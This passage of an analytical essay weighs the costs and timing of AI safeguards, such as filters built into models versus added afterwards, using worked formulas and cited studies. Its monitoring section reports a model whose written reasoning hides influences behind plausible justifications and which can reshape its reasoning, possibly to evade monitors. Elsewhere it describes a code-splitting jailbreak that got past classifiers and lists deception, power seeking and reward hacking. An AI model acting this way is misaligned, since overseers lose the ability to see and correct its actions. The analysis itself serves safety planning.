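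These graders judged whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful, so the exact figures may not apply to safety filters. The newer group also included some much larger models, so part of the difference between older and newer models may be due to size. The two experiments had different results, which suggests that the effect depends on the subject, so a developer would have to measure it for its own filters.

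### Filters with retirement dates

A filter can become obsolete even if it remains accurate. Anthropic trained its older exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and a later one from Haiku 4.5. The newer model and better engineering together cut the classifier's cost to a third. A developer has a reason to replace a working filter once the savings would exceed the cost of retraining and testing.

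Customers who rely on another company's filter may not get to choose when to replace it. OpenAI offered a family of models called text-moderation, which other companies could use to check text for harmful content. In April 2025 it announced that it would retire them, and it shut them down that October. Anyone still using them had to move to a newer family, omni-moderation, and would have needed to check whether it flagged the same text as harmful.

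A company that trained its own filter on a hosted model loses the filter when the provider retires the model. OpenAI has scheduled customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on October 23, 2026. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and even active customers can't start new training jobs there after January 6, 2027. They can reuse their labelled examples but may have to train the next filter elsewhere.

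Even tests have to be moved when the product that stores them closes. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run tests of their models, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and published instructions for moving to another product. Developers can probably reuse the most if they keep their examples and tests in a form that doesn't depend on one supplier.

### Monitors that depend on how the model was trained

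Monitoring a model's chain of thought seems well suited to being added after training, because the text already exists and a monitor can start reading it at any time. It works only if the text reveals what the model is doing, which depends largely on how the developer designed and trained the model. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

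OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to work out what the model did and why. To measure this, OpenAI used a second model as the monitor, asked it questions about Astra's behaviour, and checked its answers against known results. In one type of test, researchers gave Astra a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In another, the monitor had to detect whether Astra was cheating on a programming task.

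The score is based on

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that detects 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of non-cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the non-cases.

According to OpenAI, Astra scored lower mostly because it writes shorter, less informative reasoning and more often writes almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it persisted in two sets of tests, on destructive actions and on health questions. In the health tests, researchers inserted information that changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a different, plausible-sounding justification.

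Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. In reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write, such as using only lowercase letters, 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI says its evidence of hidden misbehaviour comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra stayed within safety limits more often than Sol did.

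The model's design may also contribute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a more efficient architecture in which some of the reasoning never appears as ordinary language. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of this technique and that the coverage had caused undue alarm. OpenAI's tests compare two whole models, so they can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

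A developer that wants to rely on reasoning monitors has to plan for them before training. The monitor starts work after release, but the developer may have to give up some efficiency earlier or check repeatedly that the reasoning stays readable. If it skips these steps, a better monitor can't recover the lost information, because the model never wrote it down. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

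Monitoring actions is less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent has to act to accomplish anything. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests. Action monitors still did substantially worse overall than monitors with access to the reasoning, and they may detect a harmful plan only after the agent has started carrying it out.

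## When does building in pay better than adding later?

A developer can compare the two kinds of safeguard by estimating how much harm each would prevent over a model's life and subtracting its cost. The calculation below illustrates this with mostly invented numbers. *Sell First, Fix Later*, one of the closest published models, describes a software company that can release a faulty product early and repair it afterwards. A patch costs about as much to write for a thousand copies as for a million, so a larger market gives the company more reason to release early and patch later. The choice is more complicated for AI safeguards because a filter also costs money for every request, and a model may lose many of its users before the filter is ready.

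### The two formulas

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *U* | Total use of one model generation, for example its number of requests |
| *h* | Expected harm per use without either safeguard, in money |
| *s* | Rate at which use falls each week (ln 2 divided by the usage half-life) |
| *b* and *a* | Share of the harm that the built-in safeguard (*b*) or the added one (*a*) prevents |
| *F* and *S* | Cost of developing the built-in safeguard (*F*) or setting up the added one (*S*) from scratch |
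| *k* and *m* | Carry-over of *F* and of *S* from the previous generation |
| *d* | Delay between release and the start of the added safeguard, in weeks |
| *c* | Running cost of the added safeguard per use |

Without safeguards, the model causes expected harm of *hU*. A built-in safeguard works from the first day, so it prevents *bhU*. The developer pays only the part of the development cost that doesn't carry over, which is (1 − *k*)*F*. So

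net value of building in = *bhU* − (1 − *k*)*F*.

An added safeguard affects only the use that remains after the delay. If use falls steadily from release, the weekly amount at time *t* is *sUe*^(−*st*), which adds up to *U* over the model's whole life. Adding up only the weeks after *d* gives

∫ *sUe*^(−*st*) d*t* = *Ue*^(−*sd*), with *t* running from *d* to infinity.

Each of these uses brings a benefit of *ah* and a cost of *c*, so

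net value of adding = (*ah* − *c*)*Ue*^(−*sd*) − (1 − *m*)*S*.

The delay affects the comparison only through *e*^(−*sd*), the share of use still to come when the safeguard starts. A safeguard delayed by four weeks misses about 37 percent of the model's total use if the half-life is six weeks, and about 5 percent if it is one year.

### A worked example

Suppose the unprotected model would cause expected harm of 100, in millions of dollars or any other unit. The built-in safeguard prevents 60 percent of it, costs 20 to develop and has no carry-over. The added safeguard prevents 70 percent, would cost 10 to run over the model's whole life and costs 15 to set up from scratch. Its carry-over is 80 percent, so the developer pays only 3 of the 15. The added safeguard starts four weeks after release.

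Building the safeguard in is worth 60 − 20 = 40, whatever the half-life. With a one-year half-life, adding it later is worth (70 − 10) × 0.948 − 3, or about 54. With a six-week half-life and the same total use, adding it later is worth (70 − 10) × 0.630 − 3, or about 35.

| Case | Net value of building in | Net value of adding |
|---|---|---|
| One-year half-life | 40 | 54 |
| Six-week half-life, same total use | 40 | 35 |
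| Six-week half-life, a quarter of the use | −5 | 6 |
| Six-week half-life, a quarter of the use, *k* = 0.75 | 10 | 6 |

The better choice changes with every row. Faster decline makes the delay more costly, which favours building in. Lower use then makes the fixed cost of 20 too high for one model, which favours adding later. If three quarters of that cost carries over from the previous model, building in is better again. Fast replacement therefore doesn't favour either option by itself, because the choice depends on how much use each generation gets, how long the delay lasts and how much of each safeguard carries over.

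Rearranging the formulas shows how much use is enough. As long as the built-in safeguard does more good per use after running costs, building in wins when

*U* > [(1 − *k*)*F* − (1 − *m*)*S*] / [*bh* − (*ah* − *c*)*e*^(−*sd*)].

Expected harm has to exceed about 77 in the example with a six-week half-life. With a one-year half-life, it has to exceed about 546 because the delay costs so little. A larger market can therefore favour building in, whereas in *Sell First, Fix Later* it favours patching.

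When expected harm is 100, adding a safeguard later is better than building it in only if the delay is no longer than about 0.48 half-lives. That is roughly three weeks for a model with a six-week half-life and 25 weeks for one with a one-year half-life. In both cases, a filter ready on release day would have a net value of 57, more than the built-in safeguard.

The second row of the table assumes that total use stays the same when the half-life drops from a year to six weeks. This requires initial use to be almost nine times as high. If initial use doesn't change, total use falls to about 12 percent of what it was with the one-year half-life. Building in is then worth about −13, and adding later is worth about 1.

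The carry-over terms also apply only if the developer has already paid the full cost on an earlier model. In the last row, building safeguards into the first model in the series would have cost 20, for a net value of −5. Adding them later would have been slightly worse, at about −5.6, because its full set-up cost is 15. By the second model, the running total is 5 for building in and about 1 for adding. A developer that judged each model on its own would therefore start neither approach, although both pay off over two generations.

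### How much use does one generation get?

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses account-level records from OpenRouter covering January 2024 to April 2026. Tokens were about as concentrated as if nine equally popular models had shared them at the start of that period, and 30 at the end. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which covers different traffic, also finds requests spreading across more models. A single generation may therefore get a smaller share of the market, but total traffic is growing so fast that the generation could still handle more requests than its predecessor.

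Developers aren't losing ground in the same way. Borri and colleagues find that the concentration of spending hardly changed across models but rose by 72 percent across developers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took use from earlier Sonnets. The company kept its customers but lost the use of the old model's safeguards. Carrying safeguards over to the next model matters most in this situation, because the same people need protecting again.

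But a developer can't fully control *U*. If rivals improve as they do in Zhang and Zhang's theory, it may plan for a year of heavy use and get two months.

### How much does a delay really miss?

The formula assumes that use falls from the day of release, but real use rises first. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that new models on OpenRouter gain users rapidly and then level off within weeks. *State of AI* (2026) describes new open models reaching production-scale use within weeks of release. Trišović found the same rise and fall in scientific papers over a much longer period.

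The answer in the worked example can change if use rises gradually after release. Suppose use climbs in a straight line for four weeks, as Vercel's data roughly suggest, and then halves every six weeks. A four-week delay then misses about 19 percent of total use instead of 37 percent, so adding the safeguard later is worth about 46, compared with 40 for building it in.

But if Vercel's half-life starts at launch, use would fall by half about 15 days after the peak. The same delay would then miss about 39 percent, and adding the safeguard later would be worth about 33. Which safeguard is better therefore depends on when the half-life starts, which Vercel doesn't say.

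A delay matters less when some customers keep using the old model. If a tenth of the initial use stays constant until retirement after 56 weeks and the rest halves every six weeks, a four-week delay misses about 25 percent of total use. Adding later is then worth about 42, slightly more than building in. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds old and new versions of open-weight models in use side by side, but its data cover a single point in time, so we can't use them to estimate how long the old versions will stay in use.

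Retirement has the opposite effect, because it cuts off the late use that an added safeguard would have covered. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put model lifecycles at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. If a model's use halves every year, a safeguard added four weeks after release misses about 5 percent of that use without retirement, about 10 percent if the provider retires the model after a year, and about 18 percent if it does so after six months. If use halves every six weeks, little is left by then, so retirement hardly affects the result.

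OpenRouter's records leave the choice of half-life unclear. Only 35 percent of the top ten models by spending were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80 percent of the top ten by number of requests. These figures measure rank, and a model can slip from tenth to eleventh place while losing almost no use. Individual accounts leave much faster. Borri and colleagues report that only about 5 percent of the accounts that try a model are still active on it in the twelfth week. Most accounts probably never meant to stay, since the median account uses a given model on a single day. New accounts also replace some of those that leave, so a model stays in use longer than a typical account keeps using it.

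The gap between spending and requests suggests that expensive models are replaced sooner than cheap ones that handle many small jobs. A developer of a cheap model may therefore be closer to the one-year case, where adding safeguards later pays better.

### Putting measured costs into the example

The newest filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs 3.5 percent as much computing as Anthropic's older design. If the running cost of 10 in the example is for the older filter, the newer one costs 0.35. With a six-week half-life and a four-week delay, the net value of adding later then rises from about 35 to 41, just above the 40 for building in.

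Built-in safeguards also look better with a measured figure for carry-over. About 70 percent of the computing for O'Brien and colleagues' data filter went into reusable parts. If 70 percent of the whole cost carried over, the developer would pay 6 instead of 20, and building in would be worth 54. In the case with a quarter of the use, building in is the better choice if carry-over exceeds about 57 percent. But the 70 percent figure covers only computing, so applying it to all of *F* is a guess.

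Some evidence suggests that added safeguards carry over well. Cunningham and colleagues turned their standard input classifier into an exchange classifier without any special training. They used the same general recipe to protect Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older design and Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. Neither fact gives a value for *m*, but if *m* were zero, adding safeguards later would be worth about 23 instead of 35 in the example with a six-week half-life.

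The delay matters more than any of these costs. The table uses delays from Anthropic's and OpenAI's experience and assumes a six-week half-life. The other numbers are the original ones, which give 40 for building in.

| Delay | Based on | Net value of adding |
|---|---|---|
| None | A filter that is running at release | 57 |
| 5 days | OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update | 52 |
| 9 weeks | The first trial of Anthropic's probe-based filter | 18 |

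The five-day case makes the added safeguard look better than it should, because OpenAI only had to restore an older version. Even so, a developer gains far more by preparing its filter before release than by making it cheaper to run.

Nobody has measured *a* and *b* on a common scale. The strict filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment removed about 42 percent of the model's advantage over chance on biology questions. If *b* were 0.42, building in with 70 percent carry-over would be worth 36 instead of 54, less than the cheaper filter's 41. But that drop in test performance doesn't necessarily mean 42 percent less harm, because someone missing one essential step might fail completely or might find it in a textbook.

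Anthropic's tests count successful attacks, which isn't the same as harm either. A trick that gets past a filter can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised hard science questions with two such tricks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. So a filter may prevent some harm even when an attack gets past it. But *a* can fall over time as attackers learn. Four attacks on the older filter extracted harmful detail on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. If those attacks had become public, anyone could have reused them.

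The earlier hypothetical costs were $12 million for a built-in safeguard and $2 million for a filter, here with no carry-over for either. The other assumptions are that the filter adds 0.8 percent to a running cost of one cent per query, and that the effectiveness, four-week delay and six-week half-life are the same as in the example. For a model that answers 5 billion queries, building in pays better if the expected harm without safeguards exceeds about $61 million, or 1.2 cents per query. For a model that answers 1 billion queries, the break-even point is about $63 million, or 6.3 cents per query.

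### Using both kinds of safeguard

A developer doesn't have to choose one. If the two safeguards fail independently, the built-in one leaves harm of (1 − *b*)*h* per use, and the added one prevents a share *a* of that. The combined net value is

*bhU* − (1 − *k*)*F* + [*a*(1 − *b*)*h* − *c*]*Ue*^(−*sd*) − (1 − *m*)*S*.

In the original example with a six-week half-life, the built-in safeguard leaves harm of 40, of which the filter could prevent 28. After running costs, set-up and the delay, the filter adds about 8 in value, bringing the combined value of both safeguards to 48. The filter is worth less here than on its own because it still has to check every request, including those the built-in safeguard has already made harmless.

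With a one-year half-life, using both safeguards is worth 54.1 and using the filter alone is worth 53.9, so the built-in safeguard barely pays for itself. If use is a quarter as high and the built-in safeguard doesn't carry over, the filter alone is clearly better, worth 6 compared with −5 for both.

These totals depend on the safeguards failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same occasions, all ten would fail 10 percent of the time, and the last nine would add no protection.

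The table applies this to the worked example, again with a six-week half-life. The built-in safeguard alone is worth 40.

| How the safeguards overlap | Remaining harm of 40 that the filter could prevent | Net value of using both |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches everything that the built-in safeguard misses | 40 | 56 |
| They fail independently | 28 | 48 |
| The filter catches everything that the built-in safeguard catches, and a little more | 10 | 37 |

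In all three rows, the filter alone would prevent 70 percent of the harm. It is worth adding only if it can prevent at least 37 percent of the harm that the built-in safeguard lets through. A developer should therefore test a filter on the finished model's failures, because its score against an unprotected model can be misleading.

Dung and Mai examined seven ways to make AI systems safe through training or design, and seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively conclude that many of the methods share weaknesses, such as a company's possible unwillingness to accept the cost or the loss of performance. Their analysis is theoretical and excludes monitoring, so it can't show how often a filter and a trained model fail together. Monitoring may well fail in different conditions, which would be a reason to combine it with training. They also argue that a method that fails more often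 can deserve priority over a more reliable one if it fails on different occasions from the rest. In the example, a filter that prevented only 40 percent of the harm would beat the 70 percent filter in the last row if that 40 percent were exactly the harm the built-in safeguard missed.

Experiments support combining different kinds of protection, up to a point. Adding circuit breaking to O'Brien and colleagues' data filter makes up for the filter's weakness against dangerous information in the prompt. The combination also did better than filtering alone against prompts containing examples of harmful answers and against direct tampering with the model's internal signals. Both protections count as built in if the developer applies them before release. Retraining the model and also supplying dangerous information in the prompt still defeated the combination, but a company that keeps its weights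 private can block the retraining, and a filter on requests might catch some of the supplied text.

The company can even make use of the data filter's weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and giving trusted customers a database that contains it. The filter then protects everyone by default, and the company can change who has access to the database after release.

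Two safeguards are more likely to fail together if they come from the same source. If a developer uses one list of dangerous topics for both its training-data filter and its content filter, a topic missing from the list gets past both. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem with Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. Attackers hid a request in pieces of code to get past the input classifier, then had the model disguise its answer to get past the output classifier. Replacing the input classifier with an exchange classifier made such attacks harder.

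### What the formulas leave out

In an expected-harm calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion disaster counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. A developer or government may reasonably spend much more than that to prevent the disaster, especially if it would be irreversible. The formulas also assume that harm is proportional to use, but a few requests from one determined person could do more harm than a billion ordinary ones. If that person acts in the first week, a safeguard added afterward comes too late, even if it covers 95 percent of the model's use.

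A built-in safeguard can also make a model less useful, as Tice and colleagues' extra training documents did, and a filter refuses some harmless requests. In the original six-week example, a loss worth slightly more than 5 over the model's life would cancel the advantage of building in. Building in a safeguard could also delay the release, which the formulas don't account for. *Sell First, Fix Later* considers release timing and finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

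People refused by one model may also turn to another, so a safeguard could prevent much less harm than *bhU*. Most of the harm may also fall on people other than the developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a provider pays for safety because its business customers will pay higher fees for a safer model, an incentive that doesn't account for harm to people who aren't customers. *Patching the Cloud* notes that a company running software for its customers bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one that sells them copies. If a developer counts only a quarter of the harm, it will act as if *h* were a quarter as large. In the six-week example, with running costs unchanged, building in would then be worth −5 to the developer, and adding later would be worth about 2.

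The least certain number is *h*. In the dollar example, the choice depends on whether a model would cause more or less than about $60 million of expected harm, and for rare catastrophes nobody can estimate that within a factor of ten. A developer may learn more about *h* after release and can still decide not to buy the safeguard, which gives adding it later some extra value.

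## Is it better to wait for better safety methods?

If a model will be short-lived and a safeguard already pays for itself, it is usually a mistake for the developer to wait for a better one. If the present method prevents 60 percent of the harm and use of the model halves every six weeks, waiting for even a perfect replacement is worthwhile only if it arrives within a little over four weeks. Safety research can protect many generations of models, so when to pay for it depends more on how long the results stay useful and on whether AI will soon do the same research for less.

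### Buying now when something better is coming

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, argued in 1976 that buyers of a new technology pay close attention to how soon they expect it to improve and by how much. A factory owner who expects a better machine next year may therefore turn down a good one now. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modelled such decisions and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

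*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), by Balcer and Lippman, models a firm that expects several improvements in technology but has no control over technical progress. The firm can adopt the best technology available or wait, and it revises its expectations as time passes since the last improvement. Balcer and Lippman show that the firm should adopt once its own technology lags the best available by more than a certain threshold.

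A developer with a working filter faces the same choice. Suppose its model would cause another $100 million of harm without a filter, the current filter prevents 60 percent of that harm, and a new one costs $5 million to install. A new filter that prevents 63 percent would avoid only $3 million more harm, so the developer should keep the old one. One that prevents 75 percent would avoid $15 million more, well above the cost. One that prevents 66 percent would avoid $6 million more, which barely covers the cost, so the developer may do better to skip it and wait for the next one.

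Balcer and Lippman also claimed that faster progress raises the threshold, but Kornish found an error in their proof (*On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, 1999). Even where the claim holds, firms won't necessarily upgrade less often. If the threshold rises from 10 to 15 points while progress speeds up from one point a month to three, the firm upgrades every five months instead of every ten.

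Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, study a firm that can't reverse its choice and doesn't know when the next improvement will arrive or how large it will be. Developers are in this position with data curation. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* credits Grenadier and Weiss (1997) with the point that, in a sequence of innovations, what a firm learns from adopting one technology can affect its later choices.

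### How long a wait is worth

A simple threshold follows if the developer can install only one safeguard on a model that is already in use. Let the present method prevent a share *x* of the harm and the next method a larger share *y*. By waiting, the developer gains *y* − *x* on all the use that remains when the new method arrives, but loses *x* on all the use before then. So it should wait only if

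(*y* − *x*) × use after the wait > *x* × use during the wait.

If use falls steadily from release, this becomes

longest worthwhile wait = usage half-life × log₂(*y*/*x*).

| Share of harm the next method prevents (present method: 60%) | Longest wait, six-week half-life | Longest wait, one-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 80% | 2.5 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 100% | 4.4 weeks | 38 weeks |

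The formula assumes that both methods cost the same and that the developer knows when the new one will be ready. New methods can also fail. If the 80 percent method has a 30 percent chance of failing, leaving the developer with the present one, the longest worthwhile wait drops from 2.5 weeks to 1.8.

Uncertainty about the arrival date alone, by contrast, slightly lengthens the wait a developer can accept. If the new method is equally likely to arrive in any given week, the developer can accept an average wait of about 2.9 weeks. An early arrival covers the model's busiest weeks, and this gain slightly outweighs the loss from an arrival that is late by the same amount.

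The developer can often install the present method now and replace it later. This makes sense if the temporary protection is worth its price. In the earlier worked example, the unprotected model causes harm of 100. With a six-week half-life, a stopgap that prevents 60 percent of the harm for four weeks is worth about 22. The developer should therefore pay for this stopgap if it costs less than 22, even if it is certain that a better filter is coming.

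### Holding the model back

A developer can also delay the model itself until safety methods improve. This prevents anyone from using the model without protection, but it also means that no one benefits from it in the meantime.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers an extreme version of this choice. He asks how long humanity should delay an AI far more capable than people if delay allows more safety work but people keep dying of causes the AI might have cured. In his model, when the initial risk is low, it is best to launch at once, or to wait only a couple of months if safety progress is exceptionally fast. Higher risks justify longer delays, though typically still under ten years. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast or very slow.

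Suppose releasing a model today would cause expected harm of $100 million, safety work reduces the remaining harm at a constant rate *r* per week, and each week of delay costs $2 million in lost benefits. The developer should wait as long as another week of safety work prevents more than $2 million of expected harm. The best delay is ln(50*r*)/*r* weeks, or zero if *r* is below 2% per week.

| Weekly rate of safety progress | Best delay |
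|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 3% | 14 weeks |
| 5% | 18 weeks |
| 10% | 16 weeks |
| 50% | 6 weeks |

The longest delays are justified when better safety methods reduce the danger at a moderate rate. If the danger falls by 1 percent a week, waiting a week costs $2 million and prevents only $1 million of harm. If it falls by 50 percent a week, most of it is gone within a few weeks, so waiting longer adds little.

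Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and he acknowledges that extinction matters much more if future generations count too. His optimal delays therefore don't directly apply to public policy, and they apply even less to a chatbot. His advice on when to pause is easier to apply. For many settings of his model, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This pause lets researchers test the finished system, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

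### Safeguards that can improve after installation

The choice also changes if an installed safeguard can benefit from later progress. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a company deciding whether to put AI into its operations, but the same reasoning applies to a company installing a safeguard.

The company can deploy the system now, run a small pilot, or wait. Next period it learns how good the technology has become. If the technology's quality is *m*₀ now and *M* later, an already installed system will perform at

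*m*₀ + *ρ*(*M* − *m*₀),

where *ρ*, as before, is the share of later progress that it captures. Suppose quality rises from 1 to 1.8. A system with *ρ* at 0.2 reaches only 1.16, while one with *ρ* at 0.8 reaches 1.64.

A company that waits pays nothing and can still decide not to deploy. A pilot costs a little and earns no operating income, but the company learns skills that make a later deployment more valuable. The table shows some of the paper's results in arbitrary units of value.

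| Expected future quality | *ρ* | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The main result is that faster expected progress can make a company less willing to commit now. When expected future quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 with *ρ* at 0.2, the value of deploying rises by about 0.11 and the value of the pilot by about 0.61. Under the paper's formula, the lowest *ρ* at which deploying is the best choice also rises, from about 0.48 to about 0.73, so the company needs a more adaptable system to justify deploying when it expects faster progress.

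Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. If expected quality stays the same but the possible outcomes spread further apart, the value of deploying now doesn't change, because good and bad surprises cancel out. But waiting and piloting become more valuable, because a company that hasn't committed can go ahead if the surprise is good and stop if it's bad.

For a safeguard, the "income" from deploying is the harm prevented. A training-data filter has a *ρ* near zero after pretraining. A content filter can have a high *ρ* if the developer can swap its classifier without rebuilding the system that routes requests, handles alerts and records decisions. In that case, the developer should install that system early, even if the first classifier is mediocre.

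A pilot could mean training small models on filtered data or running a new monitor on a fraction of traffic. It is worth running if what the developer learns raises the value of a later safeguard by more than the pilot's cost. In the paper's example with an expected quality of 1.8, the learning is worth about 0.22 and the pilot costs 0.12. The developer learns much less from a pilot that only shows a filter works on the current model than from one that produces reusable tests and labelled examples.

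But the paper gives the second period almost as much weight as the first. That is reasonable for a monitoring system that will protect many generations of models, but far too high for a safeguard that works on one model whose users are leaving. The author, Gaurav Tewari, works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, and he chose the numbers to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from data. He also treats adaptability as free, although an adaptable system can be slower and more expensive to build.

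### Experience lost at each switch

People get better at using a technology with practice, which economists call learning by doing. Some of that experience stops being useful when they switch to a new one. A safety team that has run one filter for a year knows which alerts matter and which customers trigger false alarms. A new filter with a better design may do worse at first because the team has to learn much of this again.

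Suppose an unprotected model would cause $1 million of harm a week, and a team's current filter, which it knows well, prevents 70 percent of that. A newer filter could prevent 80 percent, but it starts at 50 percent and improves steadily to that level over 12 weeks as the team learns to use it. The newer filter matches the old one in week 8 but doesn't make up for the extra harm it allowed earlier until week 18. If the team expects to replace it after 16 weeks, switching would lead to about $200,000 more harm than keeping the old filter.

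This can justify skipping a method. Suppose a third filter arrives in week 16, could prevent 90 percent of the harm, and also takes 12 weeks to learn. If the team uses all three filters in turn, the third starts at 60 percent, and over a year the team prevents $5.2 million more harm than if it had kept the oldest. If the team skips the middle filter, the gain depends on how much it would have learned from that filter. The gain rises to $5.4 million if the third filter still starts at 60 percent, but falls to $4.8 million if it starts at only 50 percent.

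Experience can also keep a team on an old method. If the third filter would start at only 30 percent because little of the old experience applies, a team that looks just 16 weeks ahead will turn it down too, and each later filter may be even less familiar. A new company with no experience to lose would pick the best filter from the start and could overtake the established company. So a developer that often replaces its safeguards should keep the parts that people have to learn, such as the alert system and the rules for handling cases, as stable as it can.

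### Research that outlasts any one model

Knowledge from safety research can stay useful after the model that prompted it is replaced. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked which kinds of work are more valuable when done early. He was writing about dangers to humanity decades ahead, but a company planning its research over several generations of models faces similar trade-offs.

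Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly, so they may work on the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or do something that others would have done anyway. For example, a team could spend a year refining a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and then the next model might write down much less of its reasoning. Better tools may also make the work easier later.

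However, Ord gives several reasons to start early. Changing direction is more valuable before people have spent years going the wrong way. Training and better organisation help for longer if they come sooner. Some early work, such as recruiting or fundraising, lets people do more later. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early could plausibly produce a hundred hours of later work.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a project has four stages that each take six months, a company can't finish it in one year by hiring four times as many people. Ord was least sure how much weight to give this factor, because the examples he knew from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

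He concluded that early effort should go mainly into choosing a direction and building general capacity, and that direct work on particular dangers should come later. He roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that attracts other researchers to a danger or shows whether it is real.

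In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be about 25 to 35 years away, partly because the median expert in a survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Today researchers can observe many of the failures they want to fix, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to delay work on current models, but it is still a good reason to be careful about designing safeguards for AI systems that don't exist yet.

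Ord still thinks very advanced AI could easily be more than a decade away, as he told Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan a portfolio of work to suit that uncertainty. For a safety team, that means funding some research that would help within months and some that would take years.

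### Saving the research budget

A funder who waits can invest the money and spend more later. But extra spending in any one year usually has diminishing returns, because only so many good researchers and projects are available at a time.

Suppose a funder has $100 million, earns 8 percent a year on whatever it hasn't spent, and needs the results in nine years. Suppose also that the amount of useful research done in a year rises with the 0.3 power of that year's spending, so doubling the spending produces only 23 percent more research. If the funder saves everything until the end, it can spend about $200 million and gets 4.9 units of research. If it spreads the spending evenly over ten annual payments of about $14 million, it gets 22 units.

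The comparison changes if research goes out of date quickly. When half of the accumulated research becomes obsolete each year, the steady schedule leaves only 4.4 units at the end, fewer than the final push leaves. A funder therefore has good reason to spend early on tests, datasets and basic understanding, which stay useful, and to save money for later work that depends on the details of the latest models.

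An uncertain deadline adds to the case for early spending, because money saved for year nine could come too late if dangerous AI arrives in year three. But if a small amount of research gives almost no protection and a larger amount gives a lot, a funder with little money may have to save until it can afford the larger amount.

The argument so far assumes that one funder controls the whole budget for safety research. There are several funders, and each may cut its own spending when another pays for the same work. Each therefore has to guess what the others will do, which makes the best schedule much harder to work out. A few large charities that share an aim and coordinate may behave almost like a single funder. Companies are less likely to fit this pattern, because they also do safety research for their own products and may do it whether or not a charity pays.

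### Automated safety research

Ord's point about better tools has become much more important now that AI systems can do some safety research themselves. If they can soon do it for a fraction of today's price, a developer might save money by waiting. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the broadest test so far.

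Automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, one kind at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request when the user disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain an unnecessary advantage |
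| Deception | Says something it has the information to know is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

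Four agents first reviewed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for testing. They couldn't train the model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so the improvement had to come from the method.

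For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

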